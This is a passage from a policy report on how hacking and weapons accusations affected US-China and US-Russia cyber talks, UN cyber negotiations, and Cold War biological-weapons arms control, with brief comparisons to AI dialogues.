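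The officers indicted in 2014 belonged to the military, while Zhu and Zhang allegedly worked with a civilian intelligence service. Part of the decline after 2014 may therefore have occurred because work shifted from soldiers to civilian agencies and their contractors, who may have been more careful.

By the time of these charges, the dialogue had already lapsed. Ministers had first met in December 2015, when CIO Dive described the talks as part of an effort to repair relations after the suspension. The senior experts met the following May, and China called their discussion "positive, deep and constructive," according to The Fiscal Times (2016). The third ministerial round was on December 7, 2016, six weeks before Obama left office. In a meeting afterward, Rice stressed that both countries should fully honor their commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned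 Price* (2016).

The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017, reaffirmed the 2015 commitments and does not appear to have met again. Neither government announced a suspension, and the December 2018 indictment came too late to have caused the lapse. As with the Geneva talks on AI, a change of American administration seems to have done more to end the dialogue than any accusation. The trade war that began in 2018 made a revival less likely.

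### Why charges stopped the talks and a threat revived them

China left the cyber working group after the United States announced commercial hacking charges in May 2014, yet it reached an agreement in September 2015 when it faced possible sanctions over a similar accusation. The timing of summits explains part of the difference. New sanctions in September 2015 would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to the United States, whereas no presidential meeting was close when the charges were announced. But when Obama visited Beijing in November 2014, the two governments made joint announcements on climate change and agreed on military confidence-building measures, and the working group still did not return, so a summit alone was evidently not enough to bring about a cyber agreement.

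China also had no penalty it could prevent by negotiating in November 2014. The United States had already filed the charges, and a president can't easily drop a criminal case to satisfy a foreign government. In September 2015, China could still prevent the sanctions, so it had a reason to send someone who could negotiate. Meng reached Washington nine days after the Wall Street Journal reported the sanctions plan.

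Dmitri Alperovitch, a cofounder of the security company CrowdStrike, told PBS that "the threat of sanctions" had led China to negotiate. James Lewis, a cyber policy expert at a Washington think tank, thought the indictments had also helped. His view is plausible because a government that had charged serving officers was more likely to carry out its next threat. If he was right, the indictments helped bring about new talks after ending the earlier ones.

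Most of this account comes from American officials and experts, who were inclined to credit American pressure. The pledge may also have been a smaller concession by Xi than they assumed, since he may already have been reining in military hackers for his own reasons. If so, the sanctions threat would explain the timing of the agreement better than its content.

The American demand was also narrow. Washington asked China to stop stealing information to benefit its companies, but not to end ordinary espionage, such as the theft of the personnel records. China could therefore agree without giving up intelligence work or admitting to past thefts. This made an agreement possible, but it doesn't explain why China came to want one, since China had rejected a similarly narrow demand in 2014.

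Obama never had to impose the sanctions, so nobody knows whether the talks would have survived them. They probably would not have, since China suspended the bilateral cyber working group in May 2014 over the indictments, a much lighter penalty. Nobody knows whether talks would have survived the sanctions that Bessent threatened in 2026, either.

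## Cyber talks with Russia, and the UN negotiations that went on without a break

Criminal charges stopped American cyber talks with China in 2014. American cyber talks with Russia also stopped that year, and again in 2022, but both times because Russia had attacked Ukraine. Meanwhile, Russia, the United States and other countries negotiated about the same subject at the United Nations. Those negotiations continued after both attacks and several rounds of accusations, although one round of negotiations failed in 2017 and no negotiating group met for almost two years. The accusations in both forums concerned hacking, and AI played little part in them.

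| Event | US-Russia cyber talks | UN cyber negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia seizes Crimea, early 2014 | United States suspends them | Experts agree on norms, June 2015 |
| US accuses Russia of election interference, October 2016 | Already suspended, and stay frozen until 2021 | Experts fail to agree, June 2017 |
| US blames Russia for the SolarWinds hack and imposes sanctions, April 2021 | Presidents set up new talks in June | Experts agree on a report, May 2021 |
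| Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | United States closes the new channel | Working group agrees on a report, July 2022 |
| EU and Britain impose sanctions over Russian hacking, July 2026 | No sign that they have resumed | First full session of a permanent forum opens a week later |

### The 2013 agreement and its suspension

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams, which respond to intrusions, would exchange technical information. Officials could send urgent messages between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that Washington and Moscow had set up in the 1980s to notify each other of missile tests. A direct line would also connect senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The White House (2013) said the aim was to reduce "the risk of misperception,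 escalation and conflict."

The presidents also created a working group on cyber threats under the Bilateral Presidential Commission, a set of joint committees on many subjects. In August Obama canceled a summit with Putin, partly because Russia had given asylum to Edward Snowden. The working group still held its first meeting on November 21 and 22 in Washington, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

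A few months later Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. The United States responded by suspending the commission, which also stopped the working group. No accusation of hacking was involved. The two governments lost their regular meetings, but the communication links stayed in place, so they could still send each other warnings.

### The warning of October 2016

The United States first used the cyber link to accuse Russia of interfering in the 2016 presidential election. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was behind the theft and release of Democratic Party emails. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated the government's response, counted at least five direct warnings to Moscow before the vote.

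The early warnings were private. On August 4 John Brennan, the CIA director, warned the head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) that interference would undermine cooperation "even on matters of mutual interest." A month later Obama confronted Putin with only interpreters present and deliberately left the consequences vague. On October 7 Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter threatening serious economic harm. The administration published its accusation just afterward.

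The message over the cyber link followed on October 31, according to NBC News, which quoted a passage saying that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. The link, which reporters called a "red phone," apparently carries emails between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). Each side sent four messages, and only three of the eight had any substance. The Americans sent technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection to it and said it had suffered some of the same attacks.

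Rice did not think that using the link would escalate the dispute. Russia had often complained that the United States did not raise such matters through official channels, and using the link addressed that complaint. But the message came more than three weeks after the public accusation, so it did little to keep the dispute private. It mainly gave Russia evidence to examine, which Russia rejected.

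It is uncertain whether the warnings restrained Russia. Rice told the committee that Russia could have done more and chose not to, but acknowledged that nobody could be completely sure why. On December 29 Obama imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials. In his *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016), he said Russia had violated "established international norms of behavior."

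The United States had suspended regular cyber talks with Russia two years before the accusation, but the accusation helped prevent new ones. Russia repeatedly proposed talks during Donald Trump's first term, but the Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning* that election interference had become too "toxic" a subject for Trump's administration. In July 2017 Trump suggested forming a joint cybersecurity unit with Russia, then backed away within a day after members of his own party ridiculed the idea.

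In this case the accused government asked for talks and the accuser stayed away. Any cyber agreement with Moscow would have hurt Trump politically at home. Shakirov also mentions another obstacle, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, who disliked arms control in general and might have rejected the talks even without the accusation.

### The ransomware talks of 2021

Joe Biden's administration made a serious accusation of its own, then began talks two months later. On April 15, 2021, it formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for hacking SolarWinds, an American software company. The hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to enter the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Fortune (2021) reported that the Treasury also accused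 Russian intelligence of cultivating criminals who carried out ransomware attacks, in which hackers scramble a victim's data and demand payment to restore it.

In May ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast. American officials said the hackers were probably in Russia but did not believe the Russian government was involved. Biden could therefore ask Putin for help without first making him admit to an attack.

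When Putin and Biden met in Geneva on June 16, Putin called ransomware a crime for police to discuss. Biden replied that both countries had accepted international norms against disrupting critical infrastructure, and that a state is accountable for criminals who operate from its territory. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, recalled the exchange in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Countering the Ransomware Threat With Anne Neuberger*.

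The presidents set up an experts' group, led by Neuberger and Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. It had met online four times by mid-July. The Americans wanted to concentrate on ransomware, while the Russians wanted a broader agenda that included threats to military command systems. American agencies had to decide which intelligence about suspects they could safely share, and Russian investigators complained that they received too little. By September the two countries had resumed cooperation under a 1999 treaty on criminal cases, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, published by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute.

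On January 14, 2022, Russia announced the arrest of 14 suspected members of REvil, a group behind several large ransomware attacks. One of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022). The official credited the experts' group and Biden's diplomacy for the arrests. When a reporter on the same call asked whether Russia was behind that day's hacking of Ukrainian government websites, the official declined to blame anyone yet.

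Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine, and the White House was threatening severe sanctions if Russia invaded. The official said the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives. Russia may have hoped to show Washington what the United States would lose if relations broke down further. Even so, the talks had produced arrests that the Americans wanted, less than a year after the United States sanctioned Russia over SolarWinds.

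### Two accounts of how the channel closed

On February 18 Neuberger publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on the websites of Ukrainian banks. Neither government is known to have broken off the experts' talks over this. Six days later Russia invaded Ukraine.

Khramov gave Russia's account in an April interview, reported in TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. He said the White House had withdrawn from the talks and shut down the channel on its own. He also said the two sides had already exchanged lists of critical infrastructure, and Russia had proposed ways to protect it together. Oleg Syromolotov, a deputy foreign minister, later told TASS that Washington had ended the dialogue in March without an explanation.

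A State Department spokesperson told the Russian outlet Sputnik that the ransomware channel was "not active" because Russia was waging a brutal war, according to Stephanie Adlam's *The US won't cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore*. Neuberger said the invasion "changed the entire context of the conversation." The two governments therefore agree that the United States closed the channel, and neither says hacking was the reason.

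Some contact continued. Biden's national security adviser spoke with the head of Russia's Security Council on March 16, mainly to warn him about the war, and the two countries kept exchanging data under the New START nuclear treaty for about another year. In April 2023 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's cyber ambassador, said "we do maintain the channel," without explaining which one, according to TASS's *US maintains contact with Russia on cybersecurity issues, diplomat says*. But the experts' group did not return. In December 2025 Khramov still said that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it, Interfax (2025) reported.

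### The UN norms and the failure of 2017

The UN negotiations began in 1998, when Russia first sponsored a General Assembly resolution on information security. The UN later set up two kinds of committee. Selected governments nominate the 15 to 25 members of a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in private. An Open-Ended Working Group is open to every UN member. Both work by consensus, so a single government can block a report.

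In June 2015 a group of 20 experts, including an American and a Russian, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or knowingly let hackers use their territory for wrongful acts. The experts also wrote that accusations against states "should be substantiated," though they did not say how much evidence an accuser must publish. The agreement came more than a year after the U.S.-Russian working group ended over Crimea, and three months before the United States and China reached their own on commercial hacking.

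The next group of 25 experts began meeting in August 2016 and was still at work when the United States accused Russia of election interference and then imposed sanctions. The group gave up in June 2017 without producing a report. Its members disagreed over how to describe the right of self-defense, the law of war and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's violation). Cuba's expert objected that the proposed text would help states that claimed to have been hacked justify sanctions or even military action.

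The American accusation may have made that dispute worse, because a government that expects others to accuse it of hacking has good reason to oppose rules on how they may retaliate. But the legal disagreement was older than the accusation. Cuba, which raised it most openly, was also not the accused government, so the accusation was at most one cause of the failure.

No new group met until June 2019, so there was a break in the UN negotiations, although the General Assembly still discussed the subject every year. In rival proposals in 2018, Russia sponsored the first Open-Ended Working Group on the subject, and the United States sponsored another Group of Governmental Experts. Many diplomats feared that the two groups would undermine each other.

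### Agreement during the SolarWinds dispute

Both UN groups reached consensus in 2021, while the United States was accusing Russia of the SolarWinds hack. On January 5, American agencies called the hack "likely Russian in origin." The working group adopted its report on March 12. The United States formally accused Russia and imposed sanctions on April 15, and the smaller expert group, which included both countries, adopted its report on May 28.

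The working group had therefore finished before the sanctions, but the expert group was still negotiating and reached agreement six weeks after them. That agreement is the best evidence that a cyber accusation with a penalty need not stop the UN talks. It probably helped that SolarWinds was mainly a spying operation. The UN norms do not prohibit spying, so the experts could complete their text without deciding whether Russia had violated them.

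That October, Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a UN resolution on cyber negotiations for the first time. A year later, after the invasion of Ukraine, they backed competing texts again. But a second Open-Ended Working Group, which started in 2021, agreed on an interim report in July 2022. Shakirov attributes this to dozens of other countries that wanted results and did not let the American-Russian quarrel dominate the talks.

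The group then created a worldwide directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each country can list a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to call during a cyber incident. The directory is weaker than a hotline because no one is obliged to answer. Countries can use it even if they have no bilateral arrangement with each other.

### A permanent forum, and an accusation inside it

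Paul Meyer (2026) reported in *Global Cyber Security* that on July 11, 2025, the working group adopted its final report by consensus and agreed to set up a permanent body. The General Assembly endorsed the result, and the body is now called the Global Mechanism. It holds a full session every year and a review every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

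The Global Mechanism started slowly in 2026. At the organizational session in March, Russia objected to the procedure for choosing the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, but did not oppose her. According to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, the session ended without an agenda after Iran and Russia asked for changes. López negotiated a revised agenda, and the members adopted it without objection when they met again on July 20.

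By then Russia faced a new accusation. On July 13 the EU said that an FSB unit, the 16th Centre, controlled several hacking groups, and it imposed sanctions on nine people and four organizations. Britain acted at the same time. In *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) described the measures as the bloc's largest package of cyber sanctions.

A week later, the EU repeated the charge at the UN. Its representative said Russia was using private companies, activists and criminals to attack European countries, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. The session continued through its last scheduled day. During the session, Russia argued for binding agreements, asked for improvements to the contact directory and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive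 work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that follows the talks.

The dispute did affect who could attend. Estonia, with the EU's support, blocked a Russian company, Positive Technologies, alleging that it assisted Russian hacking. Italy complained that Russia had objected to four organizations Italy had consulted. Eight governments objected to outside participants, and López could not persuade them to reconsider. More than 30 organizations and experts used Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) to protest the "unprecedented number" of objections. The dispute therefore narrowed the talks, which went on with less outside expertise.

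The mechanism's first specialist groups are due to meet from December 7 to 11. One will deal with emerging threats to critical infrastructure, including those from new technology. In July Türkiye proposed that countries share information about cyber incidents that involve AI. This sharing would overlap with the channel the United States and China agreed to set up in September. Other countries wanted to avoid duplicating UN work on AI governance, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

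### Why the UN talks lasted longer

The UN talks were harder to end. The White House could close the ransomware channel by notifying Moscow, but neither the United States nor Russia can close a forum that belongs to all UN members. If either walked out, the other members could continue and write rules without it. Russia has been promoting its own ideas there since 1998, and leaving would let its rivals shape the rules without Russian opposition. The US-China AI dialogue lacks this protection because either government can end it by not attending.

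Consensus also protects accused states. Russia can block any text that names it or requires it to accept an investigation, so it risks little by taking part. But as a result, the forum moves slowly and its members agree to little. In July China objected to letting the chair choose discussion topics by how much support they had, arguing that this would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting." Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that treating consensus as unanimity could slow progress and dilute the forum's ambition.

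Accusers can also speak freely at the UN. The EU, for example, could condemn Russia and negotiate with it in the same speech. To voters at home, attending a UN session with nearly every other country also looks much less like a concession than a bilateral meeting does.

Governments sometimes hold back accusations during negotiations. In early 2025, while Trump was trying to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine, a State Department official told the UN about cyber threats from China and Iran but did not mention Russia, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). The Pentagon had also paused offensive cyber operations against Russia. Fortune (2025) reported that Charlie Moore, a retired American general, told The Washington Post it was common during negotiations to "pause anything that could potentially derail the talks."

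### Did the talks last because they bound no one?

A skeptic could say that the UN talks survived because they did not matter. The norms are voluntary, and no UN body can punish a government for violating them. Neuberger said in 2023 that it was hard to see how the UN could enforce them in the current climate. She preferred a coalition against ransomware that did not include Russia and was about to bring together officials from about 50 countries. Russian officials also find the existing norms too weak, but they want a treaty, whereas Neuberger wanted practical cooperation.

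The objection is partly right, because governments would probably have fought much harder over binding rules, and the talks might have collapsed more often. But weak commitments cannot be the whole explanation. The 2013 working group and the 2021 experts' group did not bind anyone either, and the United States shut both of them down. Unlike the UN forum, they could be ended by one government, and ending them was a quick way to show disapproval of a war.

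The norms have also been of some use in accusing Russia. Obama, Biden and the EU all appealed to international norms, which made their complaints stronger than if they had said only that Russia had harmed their interests. Russia could reject the evidence, but it could not easily claim that a government may let hackers attack other countries' pipelines, because its own expert had agreed in 2015 that governments should not allow such attacks.

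There is little evidence that the norms have reduced hacking, and Russia's war on Ukraine has included many cyberattacks. The fragile bilateral talks produced the clearest practical result of either forum, the arrest of the REvil suspects. Biden used the norms to explain why Russia should act, but American officials also had to give Russia a suspect's name, and Russia had to decide that arresting him was worthwhile.

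## Accusations of Soviet biological and toxin warfare during arms talks

Unlike the UN's voluntary cyber norms, the Biological Weapons Convention is a binding ban. It took effect in 1975 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members, and by the end of 1981 the United States had twice accused the Soviet Union of violating it. The first accusation, about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, was true, but Moscow did not admit it until 1992. The second was that the Soviet Union had supplied poisons, known as "yellow rain," for use against rebels in Southeast Asia. Nobody has confirmed the second accusation, and the yellow spots the United States offered as evidence were probably bee droppings.

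The two governments opened talks on nuclear missiles soon after the second accusation. Their talks on chemical weapons had already stalled, and the US government secretly decided to let them lapse.

### A treaty without inspectors

The convention bans making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons but allows other work with them. It defines a biological weapon by its intended use, not by a list of forbidden germs. IDSA (2023), an Indian defense research institute, noted that this has kept the ban up to date as science has changed. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so finding anthrax there does not prove a violation.

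The convention has no inspectors to check the purpose of such work. American officials knew in 1972 that they could not reliably verify the ban, according to the State Department's *SIG Meeting on CBW Arms Control* (1981), a secret strategy paper. They accepted it because the United States had already given up its own biological weapons and they thought the weapons had too little military value to make cheating worthwhile for others. A member that suspects cheating can ask the other government to explain, complain to the UN Security Council or leave the treaty. Because the Soviet Union could veto any action by the Council, Washington depended on Moscow's willingness to explain itself.

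### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany published the first reports of a germ accident. American intelligence analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found signs of an emergency, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, according to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*.

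By March 1980, US intelligence agencies believed that an accident at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk had released more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require. Most concluded that the Soviets probably still had an active weapons program there. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them, according to its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980).

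The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on March 17, while the convention's members were in Geneva for its first review. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* quotes a State Department spokesperson as saying publicly that the epidemic "may have resulted from inadvertent exposure" to a biological warfare agent. The United States asked for technical consultations and imposed no penalty over the outbreak.

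Moscow replied on March 20 that people had fallen ill from eating infected meat sold without veterinary checks. The Soviet diplomat who delivered the reply complained that the contents of the March 17 meeting had reached the press within 24 hours. The reply also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to "cast a shadow" on the convention during its review, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1980). An American diplomat answered that the evidence was growing and that the United States had to raise it before the conference ended.

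The conference finished on schedule the next day. Its timing had made it easier for Moscow to dismiss the accusation as propaganda, but the next review was not until 1986. By October 1981 the United States had asked Moscow about the outbreak six times without a satisfactory answer, according to the State Department's *CBW SIG Issues* (1981).

Some American scientists also had doubts. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He thought the agency relied too much on secondhand reports. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. After Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible."

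Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, became Russia's president in 1991. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was right, and said so publicly that May. Meselson's team finally visited Sverdlovsk in June. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled anthrax, which infected meat would not explain.

The team also mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Meselson and his colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. According to PBS's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, at least 64 people died.

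Even then, experts disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated a gram at most, which could have come from defensive research that the convention allows. American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds. Former workers in the Soviet program later said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at an anthrax production plant, which supports the analysts' view that the site made weapons. A Russian general was still denying the accident in 1998.

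### The yellow rain accusation

Secretary of State Alexander Haig made the second accusation in a speech in Berlin on September 13, 1981. He said the United States had physical evidence from Southeast Asia of three mycotoxins, poisons made by molds. The American theory was that the Soviet Union had supplied them to Vietnam and Laos, whose armies were fighting rebels, and had used them itself in Afghanistan.

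At first, the strongest evidence was the number of witnesses. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that by the end of 1981 refugees, mostly Hmong from Laos, had described hundreds of attacks and more than 7,000 deaths. Many described a sticky yellow liquid that fell like rain. A University of Minnesota laboratory then found mycotoxins on leaves and stems reportedly from a battlefield in Cambodia. The toxins seemed to explain the refugees' symptoms, and American analysts thought only the Soviet Union could have supplied them.

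The case weakened when other laboratories could not confirm it. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 samples from alleged attacks and found no mycotoxins. British scientists found none either, even in portions of samples that had tested positive in Minnesota. Supporters of the accusation replied that the samples had been stored for months and that mycotoxins can disappear from a leaf within a week. Such decay could explain the negative results but was not evidence that the toxins had ever been there.

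British scientists had meanwhile discovered that the yellow spots consisted mainly of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the poison into victims' lungs. Meselson and his colleagues, who were also studying the samples, noticed that the pollen grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them. No two spots contained the same mix of pollen, which would be strange if they had come from one manufactured batch. In 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched swarms in Thailand drop showers of yellow feces over an acre or more.

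This finding explained the spots but did not necessarily explain why people had become sick. Meselson thought villagers had fallen ill from moldy food and other causes and then blamed the yellow showers. American interviewers had asked leading questions, and Hmong military leaders had chosen many of the witnesses. An American team that questioned some of the same refugees again between 1983 and 1985 found little or no confirmation of their stories. The public learned little of this until 1987, when Time reported on the team's declassified papers.

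A UN inquiry did not settle the matter, partly because Laos and Vietnam refused to let its experts visit the alleged attack sites. In December 1982 the experts said they could not state that the allegations "had been proven," but they would not dismiss the circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic chemical. Some American analysts still stand by the accusation. Tucker thinks Vietnamese or Laotian forces may have used some other chemical, such as a harassing agent. Robert Gates, who became CIA director in 1991, admitted that the agency's claim about Afghanistan had been false.

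Haig had made the accusation before other laboratories could confirm the first results and while the UN inquiry was under way. In 1994 three US Army scientists called the American inquiry "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation." Wampler and Blanton think the weakness of the yellow rain evidence probably also made Meselson more skeptical of what the same agencies said about Sverdlovsk, where the case was stronger.

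### Missile talks began while chemical talks lapsed

Neither accusation prevented negotiations on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, about ten weeks after Haig's speech. Talks on longer-range, or strategic, nuclear weapons followed in June 1982, three months after Haig sent Congress a fuller report on yellow rain. NATO had decided in 1979 to place new American missiles in Europe, and its European members wanted arms talks to accompany them. The Soviet Union walked out of the intermediate-range talks in 1983 over the arrival of those missiles.

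The accusations made some Americans question the value of negotiating. The Congressional Research Service (1983) listed as a question for Congress whether to abandon arms talks because Moscow could not be trusted. President Ronald Reagan kept negotiating while continuing to make the accusations. In December 1985, he listed the Biological Weapons Convention in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* among several agreements, some of them nuclear, that he said the Soviet Union had violated.

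The chemical weapons talks were much closer to the subject of the accusations. The two countries had been negotiating a ban since 1977. In 1980, after the Sverdlovsk accusation, Washington told its negotiators to keep raising reports of chemical attacks in Asia while they continued drafting the agreement, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. The twelfth round of talks had ended by July. Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the British government, told the House of Lords that verification was still the obstacle (Hansard, 1980). The Sverdlovsk accusation therefore did not stop the talks, and they had already been idle for more than a year when Haig spoke in Berlin.

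But his accusation may have affected whether the talks resumed. That autumn American officials considered resuming them on the condition that Moscow discuss its own suspected violations, a clear case of linkage. On January 4, 1982, Reagan decided to "allow the United States-Soviet negotiations to lapse informally," according to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 18* (1982). The United States would still discuss chemical weapons in the Committee on Disarmament, a 40-country forum in Geneva, while using it to publicize Soviet violations.

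The administration did not announce its decision to let the talks lapse. In a paper held by the Reagan Library, it blamed Soviet resistance to verification for the end of the talks and described the United States as "ready to resume negotiations." Anyone relying on such statements would have missed the American decision. The government that withdrew in this case had made the accusations, unlike China, which withdrew in 2014 after being accused.

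The reasons for withdrawing are less clear. In *Visible Fruits* (Pugwash Newsletter, 1982), Pugwash, which runs unofficial dialogue between scientists from rival countries, blamed the standstill "largely" on the accusations. Its own East-West workshop on chemical weapons went ahead that March.

The secret American papers suggest that the talks probably stopped because of a dispute over inspection, which had stalled them since 1979, before either accusation. The accusations and American rearmament plans made Washington less willing to revive them. American officials wanted to build new chemical weapons and worried that Congress and allied governments would make them tie production to arms control. In their strategy paper, they proposed exposing Soviet conduct partly to impose a "political price" on Moscow and partly to shift the blame for the lack of progress. The outcome counts as narrowing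 because the subject moved from direct negotiation to a forum where officials expected little.

The United States presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in April 1984. After Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in November 1985, the two countries prepared to resume direct talks, as headlines collected in CBW Events' *USSR and negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention* show. Soviet resistance to short-notice inspections was still a main obstacle in June 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. By June 1990 the two countries had agreed to destroy chemical weapons and stop producing them. They reached that agreement without settling the yellow rain accusation, which the United States never withdrew.

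### Information exchanges and the return of Sverdlovsk

When members of the Biological Weapons Convention reviewed it again in 1986, they agreed to exchange information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and to let any member call a meeting to discuss a suspected violation. These measures addressed the kind of problem that Sverdlovsk had exposed, but they gave nobody the right to check the information. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes verification as a missing layer of the convention that is still "elusive".

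The Soviet Union did not give the United States a report on Sverdlovsk until 1988, and that report was two and a half pages long. According to the State Department (1988), Washington wanted Moscow to answer its concerns through official channels rather than mainly through private American groups. In private meetings, scientists had learned some medical details but had also given the false Soviet explanation a respectful hearing.

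The breakthrough began in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, defected to Britain and described a large hidden program. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, took his information directly to Gorbachev, who invited British and American experts to visit. David Kelly, a British biologist who took part in all the visits, recalled in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that in January 1991 the experts entered four institutes run by Biopreparat, an organization that used civilian research as cover for weapons work.

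When the visitors saw suspicious equipment, their hosts offered innocent explanations for it. Staff at one institute said that special milling machines were for grinding salt and that chambers for testing airborne germs were for agricultural work. At another, officials contradicted technicians who had admitted to research on smallpox. The visitors judged these answers against what Pasechnik had told them.

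The private approach got foreign experts into the laboratories within about 15 months, which a decade of public accusations had not done. But Gorbachev was also opening up Soviet society, and Pasechnik's evidence was much better than anything the United States had in 1980. Kelly thought such an investigation "could not conceivably have taken place at all in earlier times." The case is therefore only weak evidence that private accusations work better than public ones.

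### How the site visits failed

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement meant to end the dispute. Russia said it had ended its offensive research and agreed to let the other two visit any nonmilitary biological site. Working groups were to arrange further visits, exchange information about past weapons programs and help convert laboratories to civilian use. The visits to nonmilitary sites took place, but almost none of the rest did.

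In October 1993 and January 1994, the American and British teams visited four Russian sites. At three of them they saw evidence of past weapons work, such as hardened production buildings and space for equipment to fill weapons. But Russia treated neighboring facilities as separate sites, so the visitors could enter them only by giving up visits elsewhere. Russia also refused to open its military biological laboratories, where Kelly thought the core of the program lay.

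Russia also wanted equal access in return, and its teams visited Pfizer plants in Indiana and Connecticut and a British company that had packaged anthrax vaccine. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to persuade it to admit the Russians. These visits helped keep the process going, but they also let Moscow shift attention from its own conduct to its accusers'.

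In 1994 the three governments negotiated rules for later visits, and Russia gave an account of its past program that the others found inadequate. The process ended without an announcement. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state, who never replied. Kelly blamed Russian secrecy but also said that the United States and Britain had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. The wish to cooperate on other matters was one reason the United States and Britain stopped pursuing an accusation they believed.

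### When a laboratory has two uses

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have provided for inspections. The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Kelly thought one reason was the drug industry's anger over the Russian visits, including the one to Pfizer. American companies did not want foreign inspectors, although American officials had complained for two decades that nobody could check Soviet laboratories.

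AI developers have similar secrets, and many of their models are also dual-use. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a hacker break in. Agreements that required Chinese experts to examine American models would probably meet the same resistance as the Pfizer visits, and the distillation dispute would add to it.

An accuser can also come under suspicion for its own defensive work. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet anthrax bomb and a mock germ factory, and planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax thought to resist vaccines. The Pentagon called these projects defensive. But according to Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, the government had reportedly left them out of its annual declarations under the convention, and some experts thought they violated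 the treaty.

Two months later, at the convention's next review conference, the American official John Bolton accused six countries by name of having biological weapons programs. Iran, Iraq and Libya angrily rejected the charge. The accusations worsened an already bitter mood, but delegates kept negotiating and their president later called the final declaration "95 percent ready." The dispute over verification did more damage. The conference broke up on its last day, after the United States demanded an end to the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol, and members had to adjourn for a year.

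Governments have seldom used the Biological Weapons Convention's formal meetings for complaints. Cuba called one in 1997, after accusing the United States of a biological attack, and Russia called another in 2022, according to UnHerd (2022). An accuser can present its case at such a meeting, but governments cannot use it to send inspectors to check the accusation.

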